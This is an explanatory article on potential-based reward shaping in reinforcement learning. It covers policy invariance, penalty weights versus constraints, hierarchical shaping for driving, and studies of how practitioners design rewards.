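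The same rule explains when a constant reward per step is harmless. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) points out that adding a constant c to every reward is equivalent to giving every state the potential c/(γ − 1). In a task that never ends, this doesn't change the optimal policy. If runs can end, the potential in the last state isn't zero, so a negative constant encourages the agent to finish early and a positive one encourages it to delay.

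Papers differ on which potential to use when a time limit cuts a run short. Müller and Kudenko treat the cut-off as an ending and require a potential of zero. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, keep the usual potential. Their time limit is 324 steps and γ is 0.99, so the term left over at the cut-off is at most 4% of the largest potential. For the stopping vehicle, whose runs last at most 50 steps, it could be 61%, which is too large to ignore.

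Setting the final potential to zero can also give the agent a positive reward on the step in which it fails. Suppose the stopping vehicle has a potential of minus a tenth of its speed, and γ = 1. A stop from 10 m/s earns a total of 1 point from shaping, whether the vehicle brakes gently or harshly, so this potential avoids the fault of the plain speed penalty. If the vehicle has slowed only to 6 m/s when it crosses the line and the run ends, it has already earned 0.4, and the jump in potential from −0.6 to 0 adds another 0.6 on that last step. The total is again 1, so shaping does not make crossing better than stopping, but the agent must rely entirely on the base reward to learn that crossing is worse.

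Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured this effect in a simulated grid where an agent must pass through a gap in a line of lava. Their potential was minus the straight-line distance to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start. About halfway along, stepping into lava earned roughly 0.5 from shaping, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. Early in training, agents with this potential died in lava more than twice as often. The optimal policy was still to avoid the lava, but policy invariance doesn't limit how many accidents happen while the agent learns it.

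### A head start for the agent's estimates

Many learning algorithms keep a Q-value for each action in each state, which is an estimate of the return from taking that action and acting well afterwards. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, the widely used Q-learning algorithm moves the estimate Q(s, a) a little way in the direction of the error

r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′.

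*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two Q-learning agents. One receives shaping rewards. The other receives none, but each of its starting estimates is higher than the first agent's by Φ(s). For the same step, both agents' errors contain the term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which comes from the shaping reward in the first agent and from the higher estimates for s′ and s in the second. The two agents therefore make identical updates, and their estimates always differ by Φ(s).

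That difference is the same for all actions in a state, so it does not affect which action looks best. If the agents choose actions by comparing estimates, as most do, they also behave identically. Potential-based shaping works like a set of initial guesses, which experience gradually corrects. When the estimates are in a table, the designer can enter the potentials as starting values instead of shaping the rewards. This is much harder with a neural network, so shaping rewards remain useful there.

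The equivalence also means that a potential can slow learning, because it has the same effect as starting values, and bad starting values slow learning. Wiewiora notes that if the starting values are below the true ones, an agent may need time exponential in the number of states and actions just to find the goal. If they are too high, every untried action looks promising, so the time grows only polynomially in a deterministic environment.

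In principle, the ideal potential for each state is the expected return from that state under the best policy. For the three cells, this gives potentials of 0.9, 1 and 0. Each correct step then has a shaped reward of 0, while the step from cell 2 back to cell 1 has a shaped reward of −0.19. An agent would only have to find the actions with a shaped reward of 0.

But Müller and Kudenko found that even this potential can fail. They tested it on a 25-by-25 grid, varying only the starting Q-values. With starting values of 1 or −1, the agent had not learned a good route after 100,000 steps. Starting at 1, it had to try every action repeatedly before the estimates came down. Starting at −1, it tended to repeat whichever poor action it tried first, because a small penalty was still better than −1. Starting at 0, it learned quickly but took longer to settle down, and changing the starting value by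 0.01 fixed this.

If every estimate starts at Q₀, the first update raises an action's estimate only when the shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ)Q₀. The designer wants the reward to be above this threshold for steps to a higher potential and below it for other steps. Müller and Kudenko therefore suggest adding a constant to the potential of every state except those that end a run. This raises or lowers the reward on ordinary steps without changing which states the potential favours. On the final step, however, the constant can make all endings, including reaching the goal, look attractive or unattractive at first.

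A smooth potential has a further problem, which is easier to see if we split the shaping reward into two parts:

F = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] − (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The bracketed term rewards progress. The rest is a small penalty per step if the potential is positive, and a small bonus if it is negative. Suppose the potential of the stopping vehicle rises evenly from 0 to 1 over 50 steps, with γ = 0.99. Each step raises the potential by 0.02, which is always more than the penalty. If the controller instead makes a decision every 0.01 s, the same stop takes 500 steps and each raises the potential by only 0.002. Once the potential passes about 0.2, the penalty exceeds this gain, so the agent gets a negative shaping reward even though it is stopping correctly. The optimal policy doesn't change, but the shaping reward misleads the agent early in training.

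### Potentials that change or depend on the action

A designer's idea of which states are promising may improve during training. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the potential can change over time without losing policy invariance, if the shaping reward is

F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

The shaping reward must use each state's potential from the time the agent arrived there. Suppose a state's potential rises from 1 to 1.5 while the agent is in it. The shaping reward added the old value when the agent arrived, so it must subtract the old value when the agent leaves. If it subtracted 1.5, the terms would no longer cancel, and the remainder would depend on which states the agent visited. Unlike a fixed potential, a changing one is not equivalent to a set of starting estimates, because it keeps changing after learning has begun.

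The agent's own value estimates can serve as a changing potential. Khabibullaev and Dandekar cite experiments by Adamczyk and colleagues (2025) in which this improved learning in some environments and worsened it in others. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, compares twelve families of methods whose rewards adapt during training and concludes that the relationship between the speed of reward changes and the stability of learning is still unresolved.

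Potentials can also depend on actions, which lets a designer recommend a particular move. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan introduced this version in 2003, with the shaping reward γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a). In cell 2 of the three-cell row, moving forward has a true value of 1 and moving back has a value of 0.81, since the agent can still return and finish. If the designer recommends moving forward by giving that action a potential of 0.5 and moving back a potential of 0, the learned values after shaping are 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for moving forward and 0.81 for moving back. An agent that picks the higher value will then move back, despite the recommendation. To choose correctly, it has to add each action's potential back to its learned value before comparing them.

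### Turning arbitrary advice into a potential

People often find it easier to give advice such as "moving right is good" than to assign a potential to every state. In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed converting any such advice into a potential that depends on the action and changes over time. While learning the task, the agent also learns a potential equal to the negative of the sum of future advice rewards. Once the potential is accurate, Φ(s, a) equals γΦ(s′, a′) minus the current advice reward, so the shaping reward γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals the advice reward.

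This guarantee does not hold, because the agent receives the arbitrary reward itself, which can change the optimal policy. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) identifies the mistake. Harutyunyan and colleagues had argued that the agent needs to add back only the initial potential, which they set to zero, so no correction was necessary, but the agent must add back the current potential at every step.

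Behboudian and colleagues confirmed this on a four-cell grid, with advice that rewarded moving away from the goal. The original method did not converge to the shortest route, even with more exploration, but the corrected method did. When the advice was good, however, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. The potential for advised actions becomes more negative as training goes on, so the agent adds back a more negative number than the one that shaped its earlier rewards, which discourages the actions the advice recommends.

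Their fix, policy invariant explicit shaping, leaves the reward unchanged. The agent learns the task and the advice separately, and the advice affects only which actions it chooses. That effect falls steadily to zero, so the agent ends up relying on the base reward. With good advice, the method beat unaided learning on a 20 by 20 grid and at balancing a pole on a cart. It still found the best route on the small grid when the advice was bad.

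The comparison somewhat favored the new method, because Behboudian and colleagues chose how quickly the advice faded based on its quality. On the small grid, they used a setting ten times slower for good advice than for bad. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good would have to guess the setting.

Related methods convert novelty rewards, which encourage an agent to explore unfamiliar states, into a form that leaves the task unchanged. One approach gives these rewards as usual and subtracts them all on the final step. Because of discounting, the deduction must be larger than the original reward. With γ = 0.99, cancelling 1 point earned 1,000 steps earlier takes a deduction of about 23,000 points. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) used *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which points are very rare, to test three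 methods: this approach, a variant that subtracts each reward after a delay, and the fading method of Behboudian and colleagues. None of the three did better than an ordinary novelty reward, which isn't guaranteed to leave the task unchanged.

Forbes and colleagues' method changes the novelty reward only when it would alter which action is best. Unlike potential-based shaping, it therefore allows shaping rewards whose total depends on what the agent does. It outperformed the ordinary novelty reward in the game. The method has to compare the true values of actions with and without the novelty reward, but in practice it uses the agent's estimates. Its guarantee that the best action stays the same is therefore probably weaker when those estimates are poor, as they are early in training.

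### How much faster do agents learn?

In the 1999 experiments, an agent had to cross a square grid in which each move succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise went in a random direction. The potential was the negative of the estimated number of steps to the goal, calculated as the distance divided by 0.8. Shaping sped up learning with this potential and with half of it, so a potential doesn't have to be accurate to help. In a harder version, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order. The potential depended on how many flags it had collected, and the state had to record that number.

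These grids had no walls, so distance to the goal was a good guide. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested shaping when distance is a poor guide. They ran PPO 160 times on two tasks, each on a 9-by-9 grid with a barrier that had one gap. The agent saw only a small area around itself. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and the other used the length of the shortest open path. They fixed their measures and statistical tests in advance.

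In the lava task, the shortest-path potential sped up learning. It raised the area under the learning curve, which is larger when an agent improves sooner, by 0.27 to 0.39 compared with either the sparse reward or the straight-line potential. The straight-line potential gave no detectable benefit over the sparse reward. Both potentials used information about the agent's position that the agent could not see, so the shortest-path potential's advantage came from taking the barrier into account.

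Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried an ordinary bonus that rewarded any increase in potential but did not penalize decreases. None of the 20 agents with this bonus learned the task. An agent could earn about 2 points by moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells forever, but at most 1 by reaching the goal. The bicycle agent had the same problem in 1998, with an older algorithm.

When the barrier was a wall and the agent could see only 5 by 5 cells, some agents got stuck in loops and never learned, even with the shortest-path potential. The negative potential gave them a small reward for every step, even for turning on the spot, and this seemed a likely cause. Khabibullaev and Dandekar shifted the potential so that standing still brought a small penalty, but some agents still got stuck. They did not find the full explanation.

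A potential close to the ideal does not guarantee faster learning either. *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a trading game with an exact mathematical solution, which provides the best achievable return from every state. PPO earned 1.57 more on average with these returns as the potential, but the 95% interval was −5.00 to 8.14 over five pairs of runs, too few to rule out a useful gain. Shaping also made the reward vary about 75% more from step to step, probably because the potential of the next state depends partly on chance. The extra variation may have cancelled some of the benefit.

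In a gridworld test in *RECREG* (2026), a potential computed automatically from a description of the task made results worse. One algorithm settled on an inferior policy, and another learned a very safe policy that earned no reward. Neither result contradicts the theorem, which is about which policies are optimal, not which ones an algorithm finds.

This distinction matters for methods that tolerate errors in the potential. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) show pairs of images from a simulated robot task to a small model that processes images and text. The model judges which image is closer to the goal, and a second network learns a potential from these judgements. They limit the potential to 0.9 so that the reward for reaching the goal, which is 1 before shaping, stays positive after shaping. The method reached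 good performance with less training in two sets of robot tasks. Müller and Kudenko argue that wrong judgements can only reduce the gain in speed, because they don't affect the optimal policy. The optimal policy is indeed unaffected, but if training is limited, a bad enough potential could still leave the agent with a worse policy than it would have learned without shaping.

For complex robots, the main benefit of potential-based shaping may be easier tuning rather than faster learning. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023), a simulated humanoid robot learned only marginally faster with potential-based shaping than with ordinary shaping, but the results depended much less on how large the designer made the shaping terms. A plausible reason is that, by the theorem, doubling a potential changes only the guidance during learning, while doubling an ordinary bonus can change which behaviour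 is optimal.

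## Can reward shaping add requirements that the original reward lacks?

Potential-based shaping cannot add a requirement that the base reward leaves out, because every policy that was optimal under the base reward stays optimal, even if it violates the requirement. Other extra rewards can enforce the requirement, but they change the task, and the designer has to work out how large to make them.

### What policy invariance prevents

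Suppose the base reward for the stopping vehicle is 1 for coming to rest before the line within 5 seconds, with γ = 0.99 and no term for gentle braking. As calculated earlier, a harsh stop at 5 m/s² returns 0.83 and a gentle one at 2 m/s² returns 0.61. A potential shifts both returns equally, so the harsh stop still returns 0.22 more whichever potential the designer chooses.

An ordinary penalty meant to add comfort can reverse the order and weaken safety. If the vehicle loses 0.1 for every step on which it brakes harder than 3 m/s², the best policy is to brake at 3 m/s² throughout, which returns 0.72. But if the signal appears when the vehicle is only 12 m from the line, it has to brake at 5 m/s² for ten steps to stop in time, and can then ease off to 3 m/s². Stopping then earns 0.77 and loses 0.96 in penalties, for a return of −0.19. Crossing the line earns 0, so the agent learns to cross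 it.

It therefore makes sense to put every requirement in the base reward and use potentials only for guidance, as *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* suggests for robots.

All of this concerns optimal policies, which training rarely finds. Invariant shaping can still affect which policy the agent learns. With γ = 1, the harsh and gentle stops both return exactly 1, so they are equally good under the base reward. A potential that is highest along the gentle stop's sequence of distances and speeds may well lead the agent to stop gently. But the harsh stop is equally good in the shaped task, so another training run could produce it instead. When the harsh stop has the higher base return, as with γ = 0.99, the influence of shaping should fade as training gets closer to the optimum, making the agent less likely to meet a requirement for gentle stops.

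### How large should a penalty be?

Most designers add requirements as penalties in a weighted sum. Suppose gentle braking overruns the line in 2% of stops and has a discomfort cost of 2, while firm braking overruns in 0.1% of stops and costs 3. If an overrun has a weight of w, the average costs are

gentle: 2 + 0.02w

firm: 3 + 0.001w

Firm braking has the lower total penalty only if 0.019w exceeds 1, so w must be above about 53. This threshold depends on the two overrun rates and the difference in discomfort, not on how serious an overrun is. The designer usually learns those values only after training both policies.

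A very large weight is not a safe default either. Suppose the vehicle can also make an emergency stop, which has a discomfort penalty of 6 and overruns in 0.05% of cases.

| Braking | Overruns | Cost at w = 20 | Cost at w = 100 | Cost at w = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 2% | **2.4** | 4.0 | 202 |
| Firm | 0.1% | 3.02 | **3.1** | 13 |
| Emergency | 0.05% | 6.01 | 6.05 | **11** |

If the requirement is at most one overrun in 1,000 stops, firm braking is the right choice, and it scores highest for weights between 53 and 6,000. This range depends on the vehicle, and better brakes that cut every overrun rate to a tenth would shift it to about 530 to 60,000.

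Economists call the break-even weight a shadow price. It is how much the other objectives worsen when the requirement is met slightly better. Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026), in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, measured its effect in simulated buildings, where a controller had to keep rooms within a temperature band while saving energy and carbon. They first used a controller that plans with a model of the building, so imperfect learning did not affect the results. When the penalty's weight was above the shadow price, the controller behaved practically the same as it did under a hard limit on temperature.

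The penalty weight that did best on the 30 training scenarios scored 0.2% better than the hard limit there, but 3.9% worse on 48 unseen buildings and 11.6% worse in the one with Phoenix's climate. A weight about a third as large was 7.5% worse on the training scenarios and 379% worse on the unseen buildings. A weight ten times as large as the best one matched the hard limit in both sets. So a designer could choose a huge weight in this problem, but the penalty would then amount to a hard limit.

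Large weights cause more problems for learning agents. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) trained a video game character to reach a goal while looking at a marker at least 90% of the time. They then added two requirements, to stay out of lava and to keep some energy in reserve, each at least 99% of the time. For each requirement they tried seven weights, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward. With only the marker requirement, all seven agents met it and many also did well at the task. With the marker and lava requirements, 2 of the 49 combinations of weights produced an agent that met both and performed well. With all three, none of the 343 combinations did. A finer search might have found one, but each added requirement multiplied the number of training runs by seven.

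One simple improvement is to penalize only violations above a threshold. In *Autonomous Aerial Manipulation via Contextual Contrastive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a flying robot learned to hook an object while a penalty discouraged abrupt changes in its actions. When the penalty applied to every change, the robot succeeded with a penalty weight of 0.02 but not with 0.2 or 2. When it applied only to changes above a threshold, the robot succeeded with all three weights. A threshold suits comfort requirements, because some discomfort is usually tolerable. It helps less with rare events such as overruns, which have no small violations to ignore.

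### Ranking the requirements

It is often easier to say that safety matters more than comfort than to say how much more. Hierarchical potential-based reward shaping, or HPRS, starts from such a ranking. Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2025), in *HPRS*, sort requirements into the classes introduced earlier: safety, then a single target, then comfort. Each requirement gets a score between 0 and 1 in every state. A safety score is 1 if the state is safe and 0 otherwise, while the other scores rise gradually and reach 1 when the state satisfies the requirement. The potential multiplies each requirement's score by the scores of everything that ranks above it:

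Ψ(s) = Σ r(φ, s) × ∏ r(φ′, s)

Here the sum runs over all requirements φ, and the product over the requirements φ′ that are more important than φ. For the car on a track, which has one safety requirement, one target and five comfort requirements, this gives

Ψ = S + S·T + S·T·(C₁ + C₂ + C₃ + C₄ + C₅)

where S is the safety score, T is the share of the lap completed and the Cs are the comfort scores. Halfway round, with comfort scores averaging 0.6, the potential is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 3. If the car hits a wall, S is 0 and the potential drops to 0. The shaping reward is the change in potential, Ψ(s′) − Ψ(s), and the base reward is 1 for reaching the target.

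Because of the products, comfort adds nothing to the potential without safety or progress, but the target doesn't strictly take priority over comfort. Half a lap in perfect comfort has a potential of 1 + 0.5 + 2.5 = 4, while a complete lap with the worst possible comfort has a potential of 2, or 3 with the base reward added. These are extreme cases, but they show that the number of comfort requirements implicitly affects how heavily comfort is weighted.

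Berducci and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated control problems, including two driving tasks in which a car either drives a lap alone or follows another vehicle at a comfortable distance. They trained ten agents per reward and tested each in 50 runs. The table shows the percentage of runs that were safe, the percentage that were safe and also reached the target, and the second percentage scaled down for lapses in comfort.

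| Reward | Alone: safe | + target | + comfort | Following: safe | + target | + comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed by experts | 74 | 74 | 20 | 97 | 97 | 34 |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 99 | 69 | 32 | 74 | 73 | 35 |
| Weighted sum, halved for each class | 96 | 75 | 35 | 82 | 81 | 37 |
| HPRS | 97 | 73 | 33 | 100 | 99 | 46 |

HPRS did better than the weighted sums when following a vehicle, but no better when driving alone, where it still failed the safety requirement in 3% of runs. Its largest advantage was on a two-legged robot crossing rough ground, which reached its target safely in 85% of runs, compared with 29% for the experts' reward and 3% for either weighted sum. On a humanoid robot, the experts' reward reached 99% and HPRS only 74%. Nobody tuned the weighted sums to each problem, so the results are best read as evidence that HPRS performs decently without tuning.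 The team also ran the driving policies on real one-tenth-scale cars, and one completed a full lap.

These results seem to conflict with the theorem. If HPRS leaves the optimal policies unchanged, removing the comfort terms should not affect an agent that learns perfectly. But when Berducci and colleagues removed them, the car driving alone kept below its maximum speed on 36% of steps instead of 99%, and the share of smooth control commands fell from 70% to 32%.

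Imperfect training and ties between optimal policies probably explain some of this. But HPRS, as published, is also not fully policy-invariant. The proof assumes γ = 1, whereas Berducci and colleagues trained with γ = 0.99. The shaping reward then splits into two parts:

Ψ(s′) − Ψ(s) = [γΨ(s′) − Ψ(s)] + (1 − γ)Ψ(s′)

The part in brackets has the safe form. The rest is an ordinary reward, equal to 1% of the potential on every step. A car that keeps a potential of 4 for 100 steps collects about 2.5 from it, while the base reward for finishing on the 100th step is worth 0.37. This extra reward therefore makes comfort part of the task, with a weight that nobody chose.

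The base reward is 0 both for hitting a wall and for running out of time, so it does not rank safety above the target. Under policy invariance, an agent that finished 90% of its laps and crashed on the other 10% would still score higher than one that never crashed but finished only 85%. However, the published formula does not set the potential to zero when a run ends, so a crash ends at a potential of 0 and a safe but slow run ends at a positive one. With γ = 1 and a final potential of 3, timing out earns 3 points more than crashing. The formula helps to put safety first only because it breaks the guarantee of policy invariance.

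*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately keeps the final potential, and points out that setting it to zero gives every run that misses the goal the same return, however close it came. A designer can reasonably keep the final potential even though this changes the task, provided they treat the extra terms as requirements and check them as such.

With HPRS, the designer doesn't have to choose weights, but must still give each requirement a formula that a computer can evaluate in any state, a bound on its worst violation and, for comfort requirements, a tolerable level. HPRS allows only one target, and Berducci and colleagues have tried at most seven requirements in total. Requirements in the same class also compete with each other because HPRS doesn't rank them. Adding the comfort terms cut the share of steps on which the car stayed above its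 minimum speed from 89% to 48%.

Another way to use a ranking is to keep the scores separate throughout training. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) trained a driving agent that estimates a separate return for each objective and compares actions on the most important objective first. The proof that no single Markov reward can put safety strictly first therefore doesn't apply. In a driving simulator, the agent succeeded more often and had fewer collisions than agents trained on a single reward. But a strict ranking can keep the car parked, because even a negligible gain in clearance outranks any amount of progress. The method therefore treats two actions as equal on an objective if they differ by less than a tolerance, which the designer has to set for each objective.

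The ranking may also be wrong. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for driving systems, starts from priorities chosen by experts and swaps pairs of them whenever that improves agreement with human judgements of driving. The adjusted rankings matched those judgements significantly better than the experts' original ranking. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) avoids ranking by averaging the scores of whichever traffic rules apply. It leaves comfort and completing the trip out of the reward and relies on a penalty for departing from expert driving to cover them indirectly.

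### Temporal logic as advice

A designer may have a rule that is usually right but should not bind the agent. Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2020) turn such rules into potentials in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Learning Tasks*. The designer writes the rule in linear temporal logic, a formal language that has operators such as "always" and "eventually" but does not measure time in seconds. In their example, a cleaning robot gets the rule "always keep the human in view" because rubbish tends to appear near people.

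A program then works out which actions in which states carry no risk of breaking the rule, whatever the human does next. These actions get a high potential, and all others get a lower one, which can depend, for instance, on the distance to the nearest risk-free state. As with other action-dependent potentials, the agent must add the potential back when choosing an action. Jiang and colleagues prove that the agent can then still recover the best policy for the original reward, even if that policy breaks the rule. Their proof covers agents that maximise the average reward per step instead of a discounted return.

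They compared this with shielding, a method that blocks any action that would break the rule. In one test the rule was to stay in the kitchen. When only the kitchen needed cleaning, the shielded robot did well from the start and the robot with shaping soon caught up. Both learned much faster than a robot without the rule. When parts of the corridor needed cleaning too, the robot with shaping learned to sweep both areas, but the shielded robot did not because it could never enter the corridor.

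That is a clear success for a rule of thumb. But if staying in the kitchen had been a requirement, perhaps because the corridor was unsafe for the robot, the result would be a failure, and the shield would have been the right tool. The designer has to specify whether a formula is advice or a requirement, because the same formula can express either.

Besides writing a formula, the designer must label the states in which the human is visible and know enough about how the robot and the human move to calculate the risks. For balancing a pole on a cart, Jiang and colleagues used a simple prediction of the cart's next position instead of assuming a full model. The potential must also depend only on the current state and action, which restricts the formulas to conditions that should hold at every moment. The designer still has to choose some numbers, such as the value of −6 that the team used when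 the robot could not see the human, although a bad choice here is less dangerous than a badly chosen penalty.

### Limits instead of weights

Requirements are often limits, such as at most one overrun in 1,000 stops. Constrained reinforcement learning uses the limit directly. The agent maximises its expected return while keeping the expected total of a separate cost at or below a threshold d. For the vehicle, the cost is 1 for an overrun and 0 otherwise, and d is 0.001.

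Many of these methods still use a weight internally, called a Lagrange multiplier and written λ, but they adjust it during training:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(measured cost − d))

The number η sets the size of the adjustments. Suppose η is 100 and λ starts at 0, so the agent brakes gently and overruns in 2% of stops. Each update adds 100 × (0.02 − 0.001) = 1.9 to λ. After 28 updates, λ passes the break-even weight of 52.6 calculated above, which the designer did not need to know, and the agent switches to firm braking. Its overrun rate is then 0.1%, exactly the limit, so λ stops changing.

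λ doesn't always settle. If the limit were 1% and the agent could only choose between gentle and firm braking, λ would rise by 1 after each update with gentle braking and fall by 0.9 after each update with firm braking, so the agent would keep switching. The best policy is to brake gently on a random 47% of stops, which meets the limit exactly at an average discomfort of 2.53. No fixed weight singles out this policy, because at the break-even weight it ties with always braking gently, which breaks the limit. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains that merging constraints into one reward has this flaw in general, even with ideal weights. It also notes that random choices are hard to justify to users, and that even checking whether any non-random policy meets the limits can be computationally intractable.

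In their video game tasks, Roy and colleagues made the thresholds easier to choose by defining every cost as an event that either happens or does not on each step. A threshold is then the share of steps on which the event may occur. With one requirement at a time, their agents met the limit and reached the goal. With five at once, the agent met all the limits but failed the task entirely, because it settled into a trivial behaviour that broke no rules. Roy and colleagues fixed this by adding a requirement to reach the goal in 99% of runs, whose multiplier also increased the weight of the main reward. The agent then met all the limits and reached the goal, and a version with four limits worked on a larger map after 50 million training steps.

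Chen and colleagues also trained agents with PPO to control their buildings. The fixed penalty for discomfort was about four times the shadow price, which should have been more than enough, yet the agent did not learn to keep the temperature within the band. An agent with an adjustable weight did better in the end. A third agent used a model to replace each unsuitable action with the nearest acceptable one. It met the requirement from the start, but its performance got worse with longer training. Each kind of agent had only two long runs, so their ranking could change with more data. They also found that a hard limit can be the wrong choice. When they rescored the planning controllers as if comfort mattered very little, a penalty beat the hard limit by up to 28%, because the limit was not worth meeting.

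Thresholds are easier to interpret than weights. An engineer can discuss a limit on joint torque with a colleague more easily than a weight of 0.3. But setting thresholds still takes trial and error. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an extensive search for limits that would make simulated bodies walk like people, and the right limits depended on which muscles the body had.

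An agent that meets a limit at the end of training may also have broken it along the way. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) notes that a four-legged robot trained under constraints still broke them while exploring, and suggests that the weights may adapt too slowly. In *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Berducci and Grosu (2022) address this by testing each new policy on recorded data and adopting it only if it is no less safe than the last one, with 95% confidence in their experiment. They also take safety out of the hierarchical potential and make it a constraint, leaving only the target and comfort in the shaping. On a simple balancing task, their algorithm learned more slowly than an ordinary one at a good setting, but much more steadily at a bad one.

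Their thresholds need care because the cost is discounted. With γ = 0.99, an overrun on the 50th step counts as only 0.61, so a threshold of 0.001 would allow about 1.6 overruns in 1,000 stops. With a threshold of zero, any overrun raises λ and nothing lowers it. The multiplier can then grow until learning collapses, as it did when Roy and colleagues set an impossible limit. They had to cap the weights relative to one another.

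Compliance with a low limit is also hard to measure. A batch of 100 stops will usually contain no overruns even if the true rate is 0.5%, five times the limit, so the updates to λ are noisy. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, an engineer would need to see about 3,000 stops in a row without an overrun.

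## How much expertise and trial and error does reward shaping take?

Besides setting the weights, a reward designer has to know how the system moves, which situations are signs of progress, and how the learning algorithm will respond to the reward. Researchers who watched trained practitioners design rewards found that many got it wrong even on a tiny problem.

### What the designer has to know

To tell whether the stopping vehicle's requirements are compatible, someone has to know that braking at 2 m/s² from 10 m/s takes 25 m, which is the kind of thing a brake engineer knows.

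To write a potential, the designer also has to recognise progress in the middle of a run. Low speed is usually a sign of progress, but a vehicle doing 6 m/s with 2 m left has to brake far harder to stop in time than one doing 10 m/s with 30 m left.

The size of each term is harder to know in advance because the right penalty can depend on the overrun rates of policies the agent has not yet learned, as in the earlier weighting example.

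The designer must also predict how the algorithm will respond to the reward, which takes knowledge that a brake engineer would have no reason to have. For example, a discount factor of 0.99 can give harsh braking a higher return than gentle braking, and poor starting estimates can prevent an agent from benefiting even from an ideal potential.

The knowledge needed for reward shaping is often split between people. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) describes reward design in real applications as a collaboration between a domain expert and a reinforcement learning practitioner. The expert can say which behaviour is better but usually cannot write a reward function, so the practitioner has to turn the expert's preferences into one.

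### Rewards that suit one algorithm

Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward function in the past year, and 22 (92%) had used trial and error on their latest one. Eighteen judged their rewards by watching the agent after training, and only two scored example runs, which uses far fewer resources. When the agent stopped improving too early, 13 changed the reward and 11 changed the algorithm or its settings; some did both.

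Trial and error can produce a reward that works with only one algorithm. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data but does badly on new data.

The test used Hungry Thirsty, a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Each run lasts 200 steps, and on each step the agent can move, eat or drink. The agent is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. After it drinks, it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again on each step. The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry, so the agent should drink, walk to the food, eat until it gets thirsty, and go back to the water.

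A reward function for this task has four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues gave each number one of nine values between −1 and 1, left out functions that obviously reward the wrong behaviour, and tested 5,196 reward functions with Q-learning. They varied the discount factor and the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the agent's estimates.

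For each setting, they ranked the reward functions by how many steps the agents spent without hunger over all of training. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Tau was 0.07 between the rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8. Ties aside, those rankings agreed on which of two reward functions was better about 54% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The highest tau in any of these comparisons was 0.12.

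One reward function gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. During training, agents averaged about 94,000 steps without hunger, out of a possible 400,000, when the discount factor γ was 0.8, and about 13,000 when it was 0.99.

Overfitting to the algorithm may not explain all of this, because changing the discount factor can change which policy is optimal under a reward function, as with the stopping vehicle. The 5,196 reward functions probably also include many that no designer would choose.

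A smaller test avoids most of these problems. Booth and colleagues took 107 reward functions handwritten by experts, all correct at least when the food and water were close together. They made pairwise comparisons of Q-learning and three algorithms that use neural networks (PPO, A2C and DDQN). In five of the six comparisons, tau was between −0.08 and 0.13. With so few reward functions, chance alone can produce a tau of up to about 0.15 in either direction, but strong agreement would have been visible. Only PPO and A2C agreed somewhat, with a tau of 0.25. For both, the best reward function was the task metric without any shaping.

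In the most extreme single result, one reward function scored an average of 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C, over ten agents each. When Booth and colleagues repeated the test over 30 further runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The gap was still large, but the change shows how misleading a few runs can be, and designers often compare rewards after only one or two.

### What 30 experts wrote in an hour

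Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people design a reward for the same task. Each had done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research, or passed a course that covered it in depth. Seventeen were doctoral students and seven were undergraduates. They had 55 minutes to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, and fully training one neural network agent takes 3 to 11 minutes. Participants tried 4.1 reward functions on average. All but one shaped the reward, although every available algorithm could learn from the task metric itself.

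Sixteen of the 30 participants (53%) submitted a reward function that failed to encode the task. In at least one layout of the grid, an agent that learned perfectly from that function would have eaten less often than one that learned perfectly from the task metric. Most of these faults appeared only when the food and water were in opposite corners. When the food and water were close together, 25 of the 30 reward functions were correct. The layout changed at random between training runs, so a participant who got easy layouts may never have seen the fault.

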